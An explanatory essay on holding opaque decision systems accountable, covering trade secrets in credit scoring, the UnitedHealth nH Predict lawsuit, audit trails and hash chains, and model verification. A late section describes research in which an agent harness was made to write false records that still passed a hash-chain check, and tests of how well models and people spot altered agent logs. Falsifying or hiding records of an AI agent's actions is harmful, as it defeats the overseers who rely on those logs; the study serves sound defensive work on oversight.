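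Explaining a decision without revealing the model's logic is hardest when the model is simple. If a vendor's points table deducts 30 points for each late payment, telling an applicant how she would have scored with one fewer late payment reveals that line of the table. A rival could assemble most of the table from a few dozen customers' letters. A vendor with a neural network can answer thousands of such requests and keep nearly all of its logic hidden, which gives companies an unfortunate reason to prefer complex models.

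### Who weighs a claimed trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its calculation method and exact data sources were trade secrets. Austrian law supported this argument, because Section 4(6) of the Data Protection Act generally denied people a right of access where the answer would endanger a business or trade secret of the company or a third party.

The Court of Justice replaced this with a procedure. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's protected data, must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

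This rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which favors secrecy as a rule before anyone has examined the individual case. A trade secret can still prevail in a particular case, but the company can't be the only judge of its own claim, as COMPAS's developer effectively was in *Loomis*.

Section 4(6) was still part of Austrian law when datenschutz notizen discussed the ruling, but Austrian courts and authorities can no longer apply it because EU law takes precedence. The Austrian data protection authority sent a circular about the ruling to the professional association for financial service providers. The ruling also binds courts in other member states that face the same question. The Court of Justice does not settle individual disputes, so the Austrian court still had to decide what this customer would receive.

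Confidential review has weaknesses. The authority needs staff who can read a model, and the customer has to argue for access to something she hasn't seen. The authority also receives the material to decide what the customer may see, which is a smaller task than checking whether the score was right. An official could conclude that the formula is a genuine secret without noticing that the company had counted another person's late payment against her.

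### Reasons under the AI Act and American law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. If such a decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that people make using a system's output, so a company can't avoid it by having an employee approve each one. The bank would have to explain how it used the score, but the Act does not clearly require it to explain how the vendor arrived at 612. The Act's entry on credit exempts software for detecting financial fraud, which fits the view that secrecy is most defensible in fraud detection.

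Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring. The proposal would also postpone the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86, which grants the right. A company could therefore argue that the right covers no systems until those rules take effect.

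American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The bank in the example would have to name the factors that really counted, such as "late payments" and "card balance close to the limit". It could not simply write "612 is below our minimum of 620", because failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason under Regulation B.

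The official commentary on Regulation B requires less disclosure than the Court of Justice does. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason even if she can't tell whether she has lived at her address too briefly or too long. She can check the listed factors for errors, but she doesn't learn how much each one hurt her application.

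The commentary also limits the lender's choice of reference customer. To find the principal reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. The lender still has some freedom to pick a flattering comparison, because the two averages can produce different lists of reasons. Both comparisons rely on each factor having its own points, so a lender with a complex model must first choose how to divide the score among the factors.

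The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot state specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on a sample form when it was not the real one. A regulator can withdraw such guidance much more easily than it can change a regulation. But the circulars only interpreted the duty to give specific reasons, which the statute and Regulation B impose without an exception for complicated models.

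California has adopted privacy regulations that extend beyond credit. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Consumers can ask a business about the system's logic and how the business used its output. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their answers without first showing the withheld material to a regulator. A Californian company can therefore make the initial decision about its own secrecy claim, which the Court of Justice stopped Austrian companies from doing.

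### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

A lawsuit can uncover much more about a company than a request for reasons can. The most detailed recent example is the case over nH Predict, UnitedHealth's tool for estimating how long patients will need care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

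The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to overrule patients' doctors. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares each patient with six million others in a database. The complaint also alleges that staff refused requests from patients and doctors to see the tool's reports, saying the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this.

UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help decide when to review whether a stay should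 continue.

Both accounts could be partly true. A physician sees only the cases that a coordinator refers, and the prediction helps determine when the coordinator reviews a case. If managers also expect stays to match the predictions closely, the tool could shorten many stays without issuing a denial. To find out whether this happened, an investigator would learn more from staff targets and training slides than from source code.

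In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question was whether they did, and the quality of nH Predict's estimates was no longer central.

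That history explains the order of 9 March 2026, in which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what the company had to produce. The *Order* (2026) divides the material roughly as follows.

| Subject | UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement; the developers' names | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
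| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings | Overall revenue, profits and valuation |

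UnitedHealth had also objected to naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage, because there were thousands of them. Elkins limited the list to staff who had dealt with 300 members of the proposed class. Some of the records go back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after.

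UnitedHealth did not have to produce its source code because Elkins was not persuaded that the code was relevant to the contract claims. The decision did not rest on trade secrecy. UnitedHealth had argued that the data, rules and code were irrelevant, burdensome to produce and disproportionate to the case, and that the plaintiffs had not tried to explain why they needed them. A court hearing a discrimination claim might well order a company to produce similar material, because the model's weights could be the main evidence.

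Cofone reads the order as a model of graduated transparency, in which specific parties receive specific documents and nobody has to publish any code. That describes the result fairly, but Elkins reached it by asking what would help to prove a broken promise, rather than by weighing UnitedHealth's need for secrecy against the patients' need for information, which the Court of Justice requires. UnitedHealth would have found it much harder to withhold the rules and data if the claims about the quality of the decisions had survived.

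The court did not decide in that order whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and it had still not ruled on that by late September 2026. The documents were due on 30 March, but the company said it needed more time to collect nearly nine years of records. Elkins gave it until 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

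Some of those dates may slip. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Even under the May timetable, a trial would begin more than five years after Lokken's injury.

### What the denial rates show

The Senate's figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It covers prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care before the patient receives it. In the table below, post-acute care is care in a facility after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare uses nH Predict for the part of this care given in skilled nursing facilities.

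| UnitedHealthcare's denials of prior authorisation | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled, but whether nH Predict was responsible is much less clear. Most of these figures concern whether a patient could enter a facility, whereas the lawsuit is largely about when coverage for a stay should end. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide on admissions. The company was also testing other automation at the time. In an early test of one model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. The committee's minutes attributed the additional denials to reviewers finding evidence that the original review had missed. The Senate staff called the data troubling regardless of whether the cause was technology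 or human discretion.

Newer figures point towards a broader policy of denial. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite reports by the health department's inspector general on requests from June 2024. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of that month's requests for skilled nursing facilities, a slightly higher share than in 2022, although the company says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023. It also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for those facilities.

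None of this shows that the tool didn't cut stays short. To test that, someone would need to compare the predicted lengths of stay with how long patients actually stayed before the insurer ended their coverage. The Senate report gives one suggestive case, in which nH Predict estimated that a patient would need 16.6 days and naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day. That patient entered the facility in June 2019, about a month before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare, so the case probably involved a different insurer.

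### How often patients appeal and win

The two most quoted numbers in the case are allegations. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove but can't yet, that patients who challenge denials get more than 90% of them reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study it cites is weak support because it covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) rejects both allegations. Cofone's claim that the company knew both figures goes further than the complaint can support.

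For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The two sets of figures lead to very different pictures of 10,000 denials:

- On the plaintiffs' figures, patients bring 20 appeals and win about 18.
- On the market-wide figures, they bring 1,200 appeals and win at least 960.

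In the second picture, appeals correct many more mistakes than the lawsuit suggests, although 8,800 denials still go unchallenged. Nobody can infer a "90% error rate" from the successful appeals, because the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was mistaken. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share should be below the success rate on appeal, but these numbers do not show how far below.

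The inspector general found an even higher reversal rate at UnitedHealthcare, which overturned 99.7% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, offers a possible reason besides bad initial decisions. If an insurer upholds its denial, an independent reviewer hears the case, and a loss there hurts the plan's official quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to reverse every denial that is appealed. The inspector general is more critical, treating each reversal as a case in which a patient had to appeal to get necessary, covered care.

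In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to approve strong cases immediately, or to deny care to the people least likely to appeal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did not establish which use the group had in mind.

Regulators could not see the rise in post-acute care denials in the figures insurers reported. Insurers had to report their overall denial rate, which hardly moved between 2019 and 2022 because post-acute care makes up a small share of all requests. The Senate staff recommended that the Medicare agency collect the figures by type of care and audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. In July 2026 the two senators complained that the gaps in reporting remained. They asked UnitedHealthcare for its denials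 and successful appeals by type of facility, the average length of stay before it ended coverage, and whether it still barred AI from making final denials.

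## What an audit trail can prove

A court or regulator can check whether a company made a decision properly without examining how its model works. It can look at why the company bought the system, which data went into the decision, who approved it and what happened after a complaint. Cobbe and colleagues call a system that allows this *reviewable*, an idea they took from English administrative law. Public officials in England have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but a judge can still review whether they considered all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones, generally without deciding whether the outcome was right.

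English courts have therefore spent decades reviewing decisions by people whose reasoning they could not inspect. Cobbe and colleagues want reviews of private companies to follow the courts in examining a decision as a process that starts long before the decision itself, but not to apply the courts' standards. This kind of review requires an audit trail, a record of inputs, model versions, outputs and human actions from which somebody can reconstruct what happened.

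### What to record at each stage

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The last column gives an example of each stage at the bank that refused the applicant with 612 points.

| Stage | What to record | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers | Why the bank bought the score, and whether it may audit the vendor |
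| Model building | Origin of the data, choice of inputs, rejected alternatives, test results | Why the vendor counts late payments, and how it checked the records |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, versions, what staff saw and did, what followed | The log entry for the refusal and the letter to the applicant |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, any remedy, what the company disclosed and to whom | The applicant's complaint and what the bank did about it |

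A company can keep most of these records without disclosing its model. In the nH Predict case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over largely this kind of material and let it withhold its source code. Records of the model-building stage are an exception, because Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the input variables and their weights so that a reviewer could partly rebuild the model. If the model is a points table, those variables and weights are the trade secret, but the vendor could still record them and show them only to an examiner.

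They also insist that a company record what its staff do, not only what its procedures require, since the two often differ. But they warn against recording everything, because investigators may be unable to find what matters in a huge archive, and detailed records about borrowers are a privacy risk.

The approach has a limit that comes from its legal origins. A judge can find that an official followed a proper process without finding that the decision was right. Similarly, a bank could document every step and still rely on a bad score.

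### The log entry for the refused loan

A useful entry for the refusal might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Two late payments (May and August 2025); card balance at 94% of the limit |
| Data source | Vendor's payment file; late payments reported by a phone company and a furniture shop |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Score | 612 |
| Threshold | 620 |
| Human action | Loan officer opened the case at 14:02:40 and confirmed the refusal at 14:02:49 |
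| Time | Score received on 3 March 2026 at 14:02:31 |

The applicant wants to know whether the bank used the right data. If she has never bought anything from the furniture shop, she now knows which payment to dispute and whom to ask. The entry helps her only because it names the source of each payment. If the bank had logged only "two late payments", she would not know which one to dispute. The bank can log the source only if the vendor passes it on, which is one reason to cover this in the contract.

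She may also want to know whether the bank judged other people by the same version of the score. Her own entry can't show that, but an auditor could compare it with other customers' entries. The label "4.2" wouldn't be enough for this comparison, because a vendor can change a model without changing its label. A fingerprint of the model file, calculated each time the model runs, would show such a change. Kroll's *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes audit logs that use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show the public that every decision followed the same policy.

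The entry also shows that a loan officer spent nine seconds reviewing the case. Nobody can tell from this whether she thought about it, but an auditor who found thousands of nine-second reviews would have good reason to question her managers. The auditor could not have found that pattern if the bank had recorded only that a person reviewed each case.

The entry does not show why the applicant scored 612. An examiner with access to the vendor's model could rerun version 4.2 on the logged inputs. A result of 612 would confirm that the vendor had calculated the score as it said, but would not explain why two late payments and a full card lead to that number. One entry is also not enough to judge whether the rule is fair. Many entries would show which groups the bank refuses most often, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as fair.

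### How a hash chain exposes changes

A bank that expects a lawsuit has a motive to tidy up its log. To make such changes visible, software can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different number, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same one. In a *hash chain*, the calculation for each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

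h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry number i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose outputs have up to 78 digits, but a toy function is enough to show the principle. It adds the previous hash to the customer's score, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits, with h(0) = 0.

| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
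|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant: 612, refused | (0 + 612)² = 374,544 | 544 |
| 2 | A second customer: 605, approved | (544 + 605)² = 1,320,201 | 201 |
| 3 | A third customer: 671, approved | (201 + 671)² = 760,384 | 384 |

Suppose the applicant complains that the bank lent to someone with a lower score than hers, and an employee hides this by changing 605 to 625. Anyone who recalculates the second hash now gets 561, but the log contains 201. The employee can replace 201 with 561, but then the third hash should be 824 and the log contains 384. If he replaces that too, the chain is consistent again.

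He has then rewritten the log without a trace, unless someone outside the bank already has the number 384. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents with a log of this kind, acknowledges that someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole log, and that only comparing it with a hash stored elsewhere would expose the change. The bank might send its latest hash to a regulator every night. It could still alter that day's entries before sending the hash, so it should send hashes often if it wants others to trust the log.

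The outsider could also be a timestamping service or a public log like the one that records website security certificates. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions both and proposes a blockchain to store the hash. The hash needs to be stored somewhere the bank doesn't control. Depositing it reveals almost none of the bank's secrets, because nobody can work back from a 78-digit number to the bank's customers or its cut-off.

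(The toy function would not survive real use. The employee could change 605 to 807, which also gives 201, and the rest of the chain would still match.)

A bank may also have to delete personal data that the chain covers. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content, so an operator can erase the content and still verify the chain.

A chain anchored in this way proves that nobody has altered the entries since the bank deposited the hash. It does not prove that the entries were true when the bank wrote them. If the August late payment belongs to another person with the applicant's name, the chain preserves the mistake. It also can't prove that the log is complete. If an officer turns a customer away at the counter and never opens a case, the log has no entry for that customer, but the chain is still unbroken.

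### Horizon: records that did not protect the accused

The British Post Office's Horizon affair shows how little records can protect the people they concern. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for the Post Office's branches, was not an AI system, but the subpostmasters who ran the branches could not see how it arrived at its figures. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and others in England and Wales between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, using Horizon's data as proof that money was missing. Many of the losses were not real. Fujitsu has since apologised for its part in what it calls "appalling miscarriages of justice".

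An audit trail existed throughout. Fujitsu told the Inquiry in its *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024) that its 1999 contract already required it to keep one for investigations and prosecutions. From the end of 2002, the Post Office could send Fujitsu an "Audit Record Query" and receive a branch's transactions. It could also have Fujitsu analyse fault logs from the equipment that had recorded those transactions and prepare witness statements about the records' integrity.

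The fault logs mattered because the transactions came from Horizon, the system whose accuracy the accused disputed. An exact copy of those transactions would prove what Horizon had recorded, but not whether any money was missing. To show that money was missing, an investigator needed evidence that Horizon had not produced the shortfall itself.

These contracts let the Post Office ask for such an analysis. Subpostmasters had no contract with Fujitsu, so in practice they depended on the Post Office, which was both their prosecutor and the supposed victim of the theft. The Post Office had also agreed to a yearly limit on how many of its queries Fujitsu would support with analysis and witness statements. Several Post Office witnesses suggested to the Inquiry that the contract's limits had affected their investigations. Fujitsu replied that the Post Office had accepted those limits and could have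 renegotiated them at any time.

English law was supposed to make up for this imbalance. Prosecutors must follow lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect, consider whether computer evidence is reliable, and disclose material that might help the defence. Fujitsu argued that Post Office lawyers routinely put the organisation's finances and reputation first. It cited evidence that staff bonuses were linked to prosecutions and to recovering supposed shortfalls. When asked whether such an objective had influenced him, one investigator answered, "I'd probably be lying if I said no."

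Fujitsu has an obvious interest in blaming the Post Office. It is also a defendant in a claim for damages by the former subpostmaster Lee Castleton, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. But the Inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, also criticised the Post Office, concluding that its leaders should have realised the system had faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025).

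In January 2014, a few months after the period of prosecutions that the Inquiry describes, Fujitsu's contract gained a broader duty to provide event logs, helpdesk call records and technical reports for court cases. Even then, Fujitsu's duty was to provide them to the Post Office.

Tamper-proofing would not have fixed any of this. The accused needed a right to obtain the records, especially those about faults, and independent help interpreting them. The loan applicant is better placed in the EU, where she can demand an explanation directly from the vendor, but an explanation does not give her access to the vendor's fault logs.

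### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and CV screening, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duty for these uses until 2 December 2027. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other uses such as credit scoring. Biometric logs must cover at least the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

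*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a credit decision. If the bank refuses the applicant in March and she discovers the misattributed payment in November, the log entry may already be gone. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists a duty to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. According to the passage of the Act reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), this documentation covers how the vendor built and tested the system. It does not cover what happened to one customer. National authorities can demand the logs and must treat them as confidential, but the Act's logging rules give the applicant no similar right.

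A company's log could also comply with Article 12 and still be useless for oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this point by comparing Article 12 with Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system and override it. A list of timestamps and error codes might satisfy Article 12, but a loan officer could not use it to decide whether to overrule a score.

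Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and a European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows the European standard would be presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has formally recognised the standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the international standard was at the final-draft stage and the European one was still awaiting approval.

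The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote if the consultation on a draft goes well, and to address the comments in the next version. Even so, the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, which would give companies about six months to apply it before the duty begins.

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* goes further than the Act in some useful ways. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the company must keep logs until it is possible to identify the harm and its cause. An "event" includes an expected change that does not happen, so a company could log that a human review was due and nobody carried it out. The draft also defines integrity as accuracy *and* completeness. A hash chain alone is therefore not enough for integrity in the draft's sense, although software companies often use the word for what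 a hash chain provides.

Under the draft's narrower definition of traceability, logs should let an authority or the provider verify that the system running was the version placed on the market and that it was operating within its intended purpose. A score could pass that test and still be wrong about the applicant, because version 4.2 may have worked as designed but used another person's late payment.

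### Logging AI agents

The log entry for the refused loan is designed for one request to one model. A bank might instead have an AI agent fetch the credit file, read payslips, get a score from the vendor, look up the lending policy and write to the applicant, perhaps with a second agent checking its work. Each step is a tool call that can go wrong. If the agent opened somebody else's payslip, the final entry would show a plausible income but not where it came from.

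*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log captures the complete decision in a multi-agent system, because the evidence is scattered among the agents. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), somebody has to combine the separate logs into one account of who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. The AI Act requires traceability but does not prescribe how to achieve it.

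Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed statement that links every agent session to the outcome it contributed to. Their main example is a change to a program, but the outcome could also be a loan application with a reference number. The format has fields for the model the company requested and the one that ran, which may differ. It requires the name of an accountable owner, but the names of human reviewers are optional. The paper describes a design and does not report results from using it. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced the statement, not that the statement is true or complete.

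Another weakness of an agent's log is that it is usually written by the *harness*, the software that runs the agent and passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records. It omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain verified the records of all 28 runs.

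Records can also omit events unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs in one set, it rejected replies without recording them, for this or one other reason, and each resulting record still looked complete.

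Careful reading offers little protection against altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to find the altered ones. They also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model, outside the harness's control, and tested it on a different set of records by comparing the records with the ledger.

| Who or what checked | Altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
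|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive because it also flagged two in five untouched records. The ledger did much better because it supplied a second account to compare with the first. The tests used programming tasks in a controlled environment, and a bank's systems would be messier, but the reason for the ledger's advantage should still apply.

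Zhao applies the same idea to claims companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this, the company has to specify which policy it means, which emails and dates the claim covers, which records would settle the matter and who writes them. In a hypothetical case, an agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the server that issues permissions has a complete log for the period and no permission for that email. One such email disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that no email went out unrecorded, which the agent's log cannot provide by itself.

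A bank could easily apply this to its refusals without inspecting the model's internals. Suppose its lending agent logged 940 refusals in March, and the bank's mail server, which a different team runs, delivered 952 refusal letters. The difference might come from duplicate letters or from 12 refusals that the agent never logged, and an auditor would know exactly which letters to look into. The auditor could also compare the log with the vendor's count of the scores it supplied.

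The comparison depends on the second writer being independent and accurate, as Zhao assumes. If the vendor sells the bank a complete lending service and runs both the agent and the mail server, it writes both records, so their agreement proves very little.

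## Proving that a hidden system obeys stated rules

An audit trail can show that version 4.2 of the vendor's model gave the applicant 612 points, but not that the model follows a particular rule, such as ignoring gender or treating nearly identical applicants alike. Constraint verification means checking that a system's outputs, or the model itself, satisfy a rule stated in advance. "Verification" covers several quite different techniques, so buyers can misunderstand which one a company is selling.

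| Technique | What it covers | Who has to see the model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | One answer at a time | Nobody |
| Verifying the model | Every input in a stated range | Whoever runs the verification |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A claim about one decision or about a whole range | Only the owner |

### Checking each answer against written rules

Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. It runs on a language model and sometimes gets the bank's policy wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check for such mistakes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines a policy as a set of formal logic rules together with a list of variables. For the bank, the check might work like this:

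1. The bank encodes a rule from its lending manual: if score < 620, then approved = false.
2. A customer asks about a loan, and the chatbot answers that she qualifies with 612 points.
3. A language model translates the exchange into variables: score = 612, approved = true.
4. A logic program compares these values with the rule and reports a contradiction.

The last step is ordinary logic and gives the same result every time. The translation is less dependable because a language model does it. If the customer writes "I was at 612, but they've just corrected my file", the model has to determine whether 612 is still her score. If it gets this wrong, the logic program will apply the rules correctly to the wrong facts. AWS tells its customers to test the rules and the translation separately.

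This may explain why AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises both "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and "up to 99% accuracy". The guarantee can only apply to the logic, while the 99%, the seller's own best-case figure, presumably describes the whole process. Taken literally, it is also only the share of correct answers that the check recognises as correct. If 950 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers are correct, a check that recognises 99% of them passes about 940. The bank would still have to test the check on its own customers' questions to find out how many of the 50 wrong answers it also passes.

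An output check doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it works even when a vendor keeps them secret. It can enforce a rule about a single decision, such as "Nobody gets a loan with a score below 620." But a rule such as "A man and a woman with the same record get the same score" compares the decision about the applicant with one that was never made, so checking a single output can't enforce it. The bank also runs the check itself, so outsiders must trust its claim that the check was switched on.

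### How CROWN covers a whole range of inputs

Verifying a model means proving something about every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Take a toy network with a single neuron:

score = 3 − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, a function found in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an applicant's recorded x is 1, but rounding could have shifted it by up to 0.1 either way, and the cut-off is 2.5. Would she pass for every possible true value of x?

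If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the ReLU term is at most 0.1. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.8, which clears the cut-off. This calculation covers every input in that range, which testing inputs one by one could not do because there are infinitely many.

The calculation gets much harder with thousands of neurons, because each ReLU can be on or off. If 300 neurons could each go either way, the number of combinations would have 91 digits. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that an exact method can need several hours for a network of 300 neurons. The paper proposes a faster but less precise method called CROWN, which replaces each bent function with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it.

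For the toy neuron, write y for x − 1, which runs from −0.1 to 0.1.

- The upper line joins the two ends of the bend: 0.5y + 0.05. It gives 0 at y = −0.1 and 0.1 at y = 0.1.
- The lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1. CROWN's rule picks slope 1 here, so the line is simply y.

The score *subtracts* twice the ReLU, so a large ReLU means a low score. To find the lowest possible score, CROWN therefore uses the upper line:

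score ≥ 3 − 2 × (0.5y + 0.05) = 2.9 − y

This is smallest at y = 0.1, where it is again 2.8. In a deep network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer, back to the inputs, and swaps the two lines wherever a weight is negative. This gives a straight-line formula whose minimum is easy to calculate. Zhang and colleagues could handle networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

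The straight lines make some results too cautious. To find the *highest* possible score, CROWN uses the lower line and gets 3 − 2y, which reaches 3.2 at y = −0.1. The true score never exceeds 3. If a rule capped scores at 3.1, CROWN would fail to prove that the network obeys it, even though it does. A flat lower line would have given exactly 3, which is enough to prove it. So CROWN's failure to prove a rule doesn't show that the network breaks it.

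Researchers mostly use CROWN to prove *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one input do not change the decision. The bank could use it to show that the applicant's refusal would stand for any card balance between 93% and 95% of her limit, so she would know not to bother disputing a rounding error. But no valid proof could show that the refusal would stand for both one and two late payments, because with one she would score 624 and get the loan. She cares about an error in that count, but she would learn that it changes the decision only if somebody chose a range that included one late payment.

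Running CROWN requires every weight in the network, so either the vendor shows its model to an outside examiner or everyone else has to trust the vendor's own calculation.

### Sealing a policy before using it

Cryptography can make that choice unnecessary. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) noted that a person who has read a published rule may still doubt that anyone applied it in her case. They proposed designing systems that can prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that the system applied the same announced rules to everyone. A rule can count as announced without being public, because the company can fix it in advance and keep it sealed.

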